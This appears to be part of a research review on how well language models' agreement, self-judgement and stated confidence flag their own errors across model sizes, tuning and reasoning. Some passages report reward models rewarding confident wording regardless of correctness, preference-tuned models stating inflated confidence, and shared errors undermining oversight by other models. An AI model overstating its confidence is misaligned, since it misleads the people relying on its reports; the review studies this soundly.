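Each model first answered with randomness switched off. For every wrong answer, it then generated 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent only if an NLI model found that all 16 answers entailed one another. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers against reference answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found one mistake.

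As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of all errors.

A similar number of repeated errors at each model size doesn't mean that larger models repeat the same errors as smaller ones. A larger model might correct some of the smaller model's repeated errors but consistently give wrong answers to questions that the smaller model answered inconsistently. Tan and colleagues counted errors at each size without tracking individual questions, so their totals can't show whether the same errors persist. Wrong reference answers would also produce apparent errors that persist across sizes, since an accurate model would contradict them every time.

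Under the definition, a wrong answer must be very probable to count as a repeated error. If each sample gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95, all 15 samples will give it only 46% of the time, but three samples will all give it 86% of the time. Temperature matters even more. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1, and its only rival has 0.20. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.94 and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it from 3.5% to 40%.

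The effects of size and tuning are hard to separate here because all nine models were tuned, and tuning can sharpen probabilities much as a lower temperature does. In the stories that Springer and colleagues studied, tuning reduced variety more in larger models. If short answers behave similarly, some errors may become self-consistent in large models because tuning sharpens their probabilities more. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes, but they didn't test either. Running the same count on the base versions would be a good first step toward separating the two effects.

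The rule for deciding whether two answers match also affects how many errors count as repeated. Darshan and colleagues drew three samples per question and called an error repeated if more than half of them matched. With a rule based on shared words, 77% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors on TriviaQA were repeated, compared with 42% with mutual entailment. When they drew 18 samples per question from LLaDA instead of three, about a fifth of its errors changed category.

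How often a model repeats an error also depends on the questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompt and checked which errors persisted. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted, as expected for questions about common misconceptions. On the medical test Med-HALT, far more errors looked like random guesses. A trend measured on trivia and school science may not hold for obscure biographical facts, where guessing is probably more common.

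Agreement can also become less informative without any gain in accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, using 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, average agreement among samples was higher for GPT-4.1 than for mini (0.89 against 0.82), but accuracy was slightly lower (48% against 52%). The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for mini. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

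The composition effect can't explain this result, because GPT-4.1 had no fewer errors. Some of its agreement came from choosing the same option letter rather than the same content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. The students who ran the main tests also wrote their own prompts. In a rerun with one fixed prompt, agreement was again higher at equal accuracy, but the difference in correlation was too small to be reliable.

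*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) provides some evidence against a decline with size. Its detector, which looks for inconsistencies about the key facts in an answer, worked about equally well on Phi-3 models with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, the share of wrong answers didn't fall steadily across these models, so the results are a weak test of the composition effect. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because they measure the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random ranking scores about the same as the error rate. On one set of questions, the smallest model got 65% of its answers wrong, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.65, and the detector scored 0.69.

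### Detection by type of error

Tan and colleagues also tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. They used four models, ranging in size from Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 14B, on both sets of questions. The table gives AUROC for one of the eight combinations of model and question set, and the range over all eight. The probe is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text.

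| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, varying errors | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, self-consistent errors | All tests, varying errors | All tests, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

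Semantic entropy scores low on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because these errors have zero entropy and a right answer can at best tie with them. In the formula above, s is 1 and AUROC is u/2, so we would expect a score of 0.46 if all the samples agreed for 92% of the right answers. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because semantic entropy was computed from ten samples rather than the 15 used to define the errors.

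Darshan and colleagues examined this circularity in their own data, where the score used to sort the errors was almost perfectly correlated with the score used to detect them. They then kept the same sorting but tried to detect errors from the similarity of the full responses. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though the gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. For LLaDA, they also sorted the errors with nine samples and scored them with nine others. The gap remained on two datasets and almost disappeared on the third. Repeated errors seem harder to detect, but the raw agreement scores exaggerate the difference.

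The drops in token probability and P(True) are more informative because neither signal compares samples. Of the three signals that require no training, P(True) did best in six of the eight tests on self-consistent errors, but it scored only 0.53 on SciQ for Qwen2.5 14B.

The probe's better results suggest that a model can repeat a mistake while its hidden states still contain evidence against it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found cases where a model's hidden states favoured the right answer but the model kept generating a wrong one. Their probes didn't carry over well between tasks that need different skills. Tan and colleagues' probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.69 to 0.79, when trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

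None of these detection tests included a model above 14 billion parameters. They also used equal numbers of varying and self-consistent errors, regardless of how often each kind actually occurs. The claim that agreement gets worse at detecting errors in larger models is therefore inferred from error counts at all sizes and detection scores at small ones. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that agreement detects each kind of error about as well at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion.

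### Consulting a second model

A second model might expose an error that repeated samples from the first can't. Asked to name Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream, a model of similar size, gave three different wrong answers. Darshan and colleagues found 347 questions that both models got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and on 67, both models repeated an error.

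Tan and colleagues report a similar lack of overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. But Llama is five times as large, and the other 90.4% includes every question it answered correctly, as well as those on which it gave the same wrong answer in most samples but not all. So 9.6% is a low estimate of how often Llama shares Qwen's errors, and it doesn't show that equally good models make independent errors.

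Their remedy, a cross-model probe, has a second model read the question and the first model's answer. One probe uses the first model's hidden states and another uses the second model's. The final error score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) · score from the first model + λ · score from the second model

The researchers chose λ on separate validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5 14B as the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all eight tests, the gain was 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different ones. The second model has to process the answer only once, so this takes much less compute than sampling answers from that model.

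Some of the gain comes from using a better model. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors, its own probe scored 0.83. Adding either of two 3-billion-parameter models raised this to 0.84 or 0.85, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the first model at all. This helps anyone checking a small model, but the developer of the strongest available model has no stronger one to use.

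Comparing generated answers requires no hidden states or labelled training data. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost et al., 2026) measures how similar a model's sampled answers are to one another and subtracts their similarity to other models' answers to get the extra uncertainty. If a model's answers have a similarity of 1 to one another but only 0.3 to other models' answers, the extra uncertainty is 0.7. Among the 5% of answers with the most self-agreement, the extra uncertainty was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

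Using two samples from each of five models, instead of ten from one, improved average AUROC on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gains were smaller when a question had several valid answers, because correct answers then also differ between models.

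This problem is extreme for biographies, because two accurate ones can contain largely different facts. The second model would have to judge each claim separately or answer a question about it.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second model is less useful if it shares the first one's errors, and multiple-choice results suggest that more accurate models share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

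*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. It compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, so tuning may contribute to shared errors as well as repeated ones.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy of majority voting. On the law questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

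These studies probably overstate the problem of shared errors for open answers, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and often one is especially tempting. Shared errors may also reflect faulty answer keys. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance, but on one of the questions that every model was marked wrong on, the key listed B and all of them chose D.

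Evidence from free responses is more limited. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). On GPQA Diamond, they all failed on 12.7% of the questions in free-response form but on almost none in multiple-choice form, where a few of the 67 will usually pick the right letter by luck. These figures don't record how often the wrong answers matched, and where they differed, the disagreement would still be a warning.

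Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to checking claims. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same fixed statements, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

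p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of probe on the models' hidden states, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The formula helps explain why lowering the correlation had so little effect. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce joint acceptance to 4.2%.

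## Self-judgement and stated confidence in larger and tuned models

Asking a model about its own claim takes less compute than drawing more samples or running a second model. For the reply to be useful, the model has to tell true claims from false ones and report its judgement on a scale that keeps the difference visible. P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True", mostly tests the first ability, while a written confidence such as "95%" tests both.

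*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) already kept the two measures apart in its tests of GPT-3.

### A good judge with a poor scale

The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is common.

| Claim | True? | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earhart was American | yes | 0.97 | 95% |
| She flew alone across the Atlantic in 1932 | yes | 0.88 | 95% |
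| She landed in Paris | no | 0.75 | 95% |
| Harry Manning was her last navigator | no | 0.40 | 90% |

P(True) ranks both true claims above both false ones, so its AUROC is 1. The model states the same confidence for the false Paris claim as for the two true claims, which lowers the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.75. Its stated confidence also averages 94%, although only half the claims are true. If the model had answered "95%" to the Manning claim too, the AUROC of stated confidence would be 0.5, even though the model's judgement of the claims would be as good as before.

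Phi-3, a tuned model with 3.8 billion parameters, shows a gap of this kind on short answers. In tests from *GrACE* (2025), its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on SciQ, compared with 0.63 and 0.56 for its stated confidence. However, P(True) was not well calibrated. Its ECE on SciQ was 0.32, only slightly better than the 0.37 for stated confidence.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, give another reason to separate the two abilities. They first trained models to report how often their own samples agree, which requires no labelled answers, and then adjusted the reports using 1,000 labelled answers. This worked about 98% as well as training on more than 560,000 labelled answers. Evidently, the models mostly had to learn how to express a signal they already had.

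Stated confidence doesn't always do worse than P(True). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares them on 99 TriviaQA questions per model. AUROC was higher for stated confidence with a DeepSeek model (0.96 against 0.92) and for P(True) with Anthropic's Sonnet (0.96 against 0.94). The DeepSeek model got only nine questions wrong, so small differences in its AUROC mean little. Its P(True) averaged 0.78 although its accuracy was 91%, so P(True) can also be too low.

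Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies the same answer. A researcher who pastes a claim into a fresh prompt may therefore get a lower P(True) than one who asks about it in the original conversation.

### P(True) from 800 million to 52 billion parameters

Kadavath and colleagues ran the best-known test of self-judgement across model sizes in 2022. They used the four base models from their multiple-choice tests, so tuning did not affect the results. They began with answers the models hadn't written, taking the correct option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question in a large collection called BIG-Bench. Each prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The 52-billion-parameter model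 was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident at probabilities near 0 and 1.

The models then had the harder task of judging their own answers to trivia and arithmetic questions, grade-school mathematics problems, programming tasks and Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped a lot on short answers, but less on mathematics and code, where answers are longer.

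Self-judgement improved with model size in almost all cases, even though a larger model's own mistakes are more plausible and so harder to catch. Models of every size were better at telling right from wrong in a small model's answers than in a large model's.

Kadavath and colleagues also compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers with P(True) above 0.5. The gap grew with model size, which they took as a sign that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the gap can grow without any improvement in checking. Suppose two models check equally well, each giving a P(True) above 0.5 to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the first model is right 10% of the time overall, it is right on 18% of the answers above the threshold, a gain of 8 points. If the second is right 50% of the time overall, it is right on 67% of them,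 a gain of 17 points.

The Brier score, by contrast, can favor small models. It did not improve with size on the programming tasks, because the smallest models' programs almost never worked and "False" was nearly always the correct verdict. The finding that larger base models judge themselves better probably holds despite these problems, because it rests on several measures and tasks, but the size of the improvement is hard to determine.

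There is limited evidence on P(True) for tuned models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.06 to 0.08 for Phi-2 on grade-school science questions, depending on the prompt, and 0.32 to 0.34 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The newer and larger model was much worse calibrated, but comparing two unrelated models doesn't establish whether size or tuning was responsible.

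### Larger models and the same 90%

Recent studies of model size mostly measure confidence by having the model state it as a number. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Each model wrote a short analysis, chose an option and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the tuned versions of two model families, without long reasoning.

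| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
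| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

ECE falls at every step, but the last column suggests that this is because accuracy rises while average confidence barely changes. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy back gives the average confidence. For Qwen3, this sum is about 0.9 at every size, even though the smallest model is right a quarter of the time and the largest more than two thirds of the time.

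*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found the same thing by looking directly at the stated numbers. Across 11 tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the median stated confidence was always between 0.80 and 1.00. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards a stated confidence that barely changes, and the table above supports this.

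AUROC is therefore the more informative measure of how size affects stated confidence. In Shen's tests, it rose from 0.52 to 0.66 on science questions between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 14B, and from 0.48 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA, but even 0.66 is a weak signal. A low ECE can be misleading, as with Gemma 3 12B. It got 89% of the science questions right and had an ECE of only 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for identifying the 11% it got wrong.

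Tao and colleagues found that Llama models improve up to 405 billion parameters, while Qwen3 stops improving at about 8 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family also levels off, with AUROCs of 0.71 for nano, 0.77 for mini and 0.75 for the full model. The smallest models' scores are uncertain because Tao and colleagues dropped replies that didn't follow the requested format. These made up about 17% of replies on average, and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3 0.6B.

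Other studies also find that stated confidence improves with model size, but they differ on how strong the effect is. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) finds that the AUROC of stated confidence starts low and generally rises with size in reasoning models from 4 to 120 billion parameters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a mild improvement with size that is often inconsistent across models and ways of measuring confidence.

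A model can also express confidence in words. Tao and colleagues had a second model read each answer and rate how certain it sounded, based on hedges such as "probably". Averaged over all 80 models, these ratings had better AUROC and ECE than the confidence numbers the models stated. But Qwen3 0.6B had an AUROC of 0.76, higher than the 0.71 of Qwen3 32B. Small models often ignored the instructions or wrote confused answers. These answers were usually wrong, and the second model rated them as uncertain. The small model's score therefore reflects the second model's ability to spot a bad answer more than the small model's knowledge of its own limits.

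### Stated confidence in the first preference-tuned chatbots

Much of the optimism about stated confidence in tuned models comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The study tested four closed models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1 and Claude 2) and one open model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, all tuned with RLHF. The models gave free-form answers to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA, and GPT models checked these answers against the references.

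In their simplest prompt, Tian and colleagues asked the model for a guess and the probability that it was correct. In other prompts, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, asked for the probability in a separate turn, or had the model choose a phrase on a scale from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

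Tian and colleagues compared these stated confidences with the probability of the answer. Token probabilities weren't available for the closed models, so they estimated the answer's probability as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. The comparison usually cited as stated confidence against token probability is therefore between stated confidence and agreement among samples.

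The table shows results for the simplest prompt. The first number in each cell is for the sampled probability and the second is for stated confidence. To calculate selective accuracy, a researcher ranks the answers by confidence, keeps a growing share from the top and averages the accuracy across those shares. A higher selective accuracy is better.

| Model | Measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
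|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ECE | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| | selective accuracy | 0.869 / 0.879 | 0.752 / 0.744 | 0.418 / 0.545 |
| GPT-4 | ECE | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| | selective accuracy | 0.950 / 0.937 | 0.820 / 0.843 | 0.462 / 0.622 |
| Claude 1 | ECE | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| | selective accuracy | 0.915 / 0.839 | 0.786 / 0.663 | 0.418 / 0.411 |
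| Claude 2 | ECE | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| | selective accuracy | 0.882 / 0.903 | 0.762 / 0.776 | 0.319 / 0.573 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | ECE | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |
| | selective accuracy | 0.865 / 0.793 | 0.707 / 0.648 | 0.407 / 0.502 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for more guesses lowered ECE further. ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four, perhaps because listing alternatives makes it harder to assign 95% confidence to any one of them. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

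Stated confidence had less of an advantage in selective accuracy, where it was ahead in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. Llama-2-70B-Chat had the most clearly mixed results. Its stated confidence had a lower ECE on all three datasets, but was worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on TriviaQA and SciQ. Selective accuracy isn't a pure measure of ranking, because it also depends on how many answers are right, and the prompts could change the answers. Still, the advantage of stated confidence in this study was mostly in calibration.

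ChatGPT's self-judgement did worse than either of the other signals. When it was asked whether its answer was true, with the probability again estimated from samples, its ECE was 0.16 on TriviaQA and 0.31 on SciQ. For Phi-3, P(True) did better than stated confidence, so neither is consistently better across tuned models.

### Why this doesn't credit tuning

Tian and colleagues compared answer probabilities with stated confidence in the same tuned models, but never asked a base model to state its confidence. Stated confidence can become the better calibrated signal after tuning without improving. This would happen if a base model had an ECE of 0.05 for its answer probabilities and 0.20 for its stated confidence, and tuning raised the first to 0.30 and left the second unchanged. Tian and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF is consistent with part of this example, because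 the calibration of the model's probabilities generally got worse.

Only a comparison of base and tuned versions can settle the question, and such comparisons have had mixed results. In the paired tests by Proskurina and colleagues, tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence in some models and worsened it in others. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. The average ECE of stated confidence was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for tuned ones.

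Tao and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3. At all six sizes where they tested both versions, the tuned model's stated confidence had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the base model's. At 8 billion parameters, for example, ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.32 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.71.

The prompts may explain part of the conflict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues showed base models two worked examples of the format. Tao and colleagues gave all their models the same written instructions without examples, and base models haven't been separately trained to follow instructions. The model family may also matter. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, Qwen's stated confidence improved on all three question sets, while the results for Mistral and Llama were mixed.

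A base model and a finished chat model also differ by several training stages, which could have opposing effects. SFT could teach a model to give a sensible confidence score when asked, and preference tuning could then raise that score.

### A reward for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the reward models used for RLHF give higher scores to responses that express more confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. They looked for this effect in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*.

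To test this, they took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset that marks one response in each pair as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). They added a prompt that explained a confidence scale from 0 to 10, and then attached a random score to the end of each response. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The reward models then chose between responses in four conditions:

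| Condition | Choice |
|---|---|
| Original | chosen response or rejected response, no scores |
| Same chosen response | high score or low score |
| Same rejected response | high score or low score |
| Reversed | chosen response with a low score or rejected response with a high score |

When the two responses had identical text, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the high score, whether the text came from the chosen or the rejected response. In the reversed condition, they gave a higher reward to the rejected response much more often than they had without scores. Leng and colleagues tested both an ordinary reward model and Tülu 2 7B after DPO, which can serve as a reward model because DPO implicitly trains one.

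The preference for high confidence scores on chosen responses is reasonable, since a good answer deserves confidence. The result for rejected responses is worrying, though some of them may be accurate. Responses in such datasets also differ in length and tone, which may be why some were rejected. The test shows that reward models reward stated confidence whether or not it is deserved, but it doesn't show how often they do so on false claims.

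Such a bias would damage both calibration and discrimination. Suppose a model can state either 6 or 9 out of 10. Before RLHF, it states 9 on 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of ½ · (1 + 0.6 − 0.3) = 0.65. Now suppose the reward model adds 0.2 for a 9, regardless of the answer. With β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum of preference tuning multiplies the odds of a 9 by e², or 7.4:

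right answers: odds 1.5 × 7.4 = 11.1, so a 9 appears 92% of the time

wrong answers: odds 0.43 × 7.4 = 3.2, so a 9 appears 76% of the time

AUROC drops to 0.58. The bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, but confidence in right answers was already closer to 100%, so the gap narrows. A larger bonus would push confidence in both towards 100% and AUROC towards 0.5.

In comparisons of models before and after RLHF, stated confidence generally became higher and less reliable, as expected. On CommonsenseQA, Leng and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 10 from a Llama 3 8B model after SFT and after further training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF), and from Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO. In both pairs, the SFT model used a range of scores and the preference-tuned one gave mostly high ones. In their own PPO runs on Llama 3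 8B and Mistral 7B, tested on six datasets, stated confidence generally had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC after PPO, even though accuracy mostly went up.

These comparisons separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT, which the base-to-chat comparisons can't do. They are compatible with the Qwen3 results, because Tao and colleagues measured the combined effect of all post-training stages.

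In the standard PPO runs, the prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the biased reward model had few chances to reward a high one. To make the language model overconfident, the bias would have to favor confident wording in ordinary answers, and that confidence would then have to carry over to the scores. A variant in which some prompts did ask for scores gives better evidence of a link. With the same prompts, replacing the biased reward model with a corrected one improved calibration, so the reward model's preferences do affect the confidence the language model states.

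A model that has learned to state high confidence may still have a more accurate internal judgement of whether its answers are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a direction in a base model's hidden states that corresponds to confidence. Adding this direction to the hidden states of the tuned version changed its stated confidence in all three model families tested, so tuning doesn't erase the mechanism that sets stated confidence. This doesn't prove that the tuned model's own position along the direction still tracks whether its answers are right, because the experiment shows only that changing the position changes the stated confidence.

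### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, trying alternatives and checking their work. A confidence stated at the end can draw on all of that reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary tuned models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The table gives results on TriviaQA, where long reasoning hardly changes accuracy.

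| Model | Reasoning? | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | no | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | yes | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4 | no | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| GLM-Z1 | yes | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| EXAONE 3.5 Instruct | no | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| EXAONE Deep | yes | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The lower ECE reflects differences in stated confidence rather than accuracy rising towards a fixed 90%, because accuracy is similar within each pair. More than 80% of Qwen2.5 Instruct's answers fell in the top two confidence levels, while R1-Distill-Qwen's were spread more widely, though rarely below 55%.

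Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. This count may be unreliable, because the results listed for Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to those for QwQ, another of the six reasoning models.

To find the cause, they interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. In one example, the model settled on the right answer immediately, but its confidence fell when it considered an alternative and rose again when it rejected that alternative. Removing the alternatives and second thoughts from the reasoning made calibration worse, and ordinary models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of reasoning in this style. The benefit seems to come from the written reasoning more than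 from any lasting change to the model.

Multiple-choice tests can hide this benefit. Ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. This difference raised their AUROC, but it wouldn't help with a claim in a biography, which has no list of options.

On harder questions, some of the apparent gain in calibration is again a gain in accuracy. In Tao and colleagues' tests, switching on Qwen3 8B's thinking mode cut ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.32 to 0.07, but accuracy rose by the same amount, from 59% to 84%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) shows a similar effect of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen3 8B's ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.17, and a rise in accuracy from 44% to 72% accounts for nearly all of the drop. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.64 to 0.82, which higher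 accuracy doesn't explain so easily.

### A few samples and a stated number

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tests whether drawing more samples from a reasoning model is worth the extra computation, since each sample requires another long chain of thought. It covers three models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers drew ten answers per question, each with a stated confidence, and repeatedly picked K of them at random. They scored the most common answer in three ways: by the share of the K samples that gave it, by the average stated confidence of those samples, and by the average of these two numbers.

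The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. The tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro, except for GSM8K, AIME (60 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond.

| Task | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.787 | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.824 |
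| AIME | 0.664 | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Health | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.718 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Biology | 0.724 | 0.771 | 0.745 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| Chemistry | 0.780 | 0.830 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| Economics | 0.697 | 0.741 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
| Physics | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| Computer science | 0.720 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Engineering | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
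| GPQA Diamond | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Psychology | 0.681 | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| Business | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| History | 0.636 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Philosophy | 0.717 | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Other subjects | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.778 | 0.797 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two samples beat using either signal alone over eight samples on 14 of the 17 tasks. Agreement over eight samples did better on AIME and law, and stated confidence over eight samples did better on GPQA Diamond. Some of the wins are tiny, such as 0.777 against 0.775 on GSM8K, but even a tie would be a good result with a quarter of the samples. Combining both signals over eight samples did better than combining them over two on every task.

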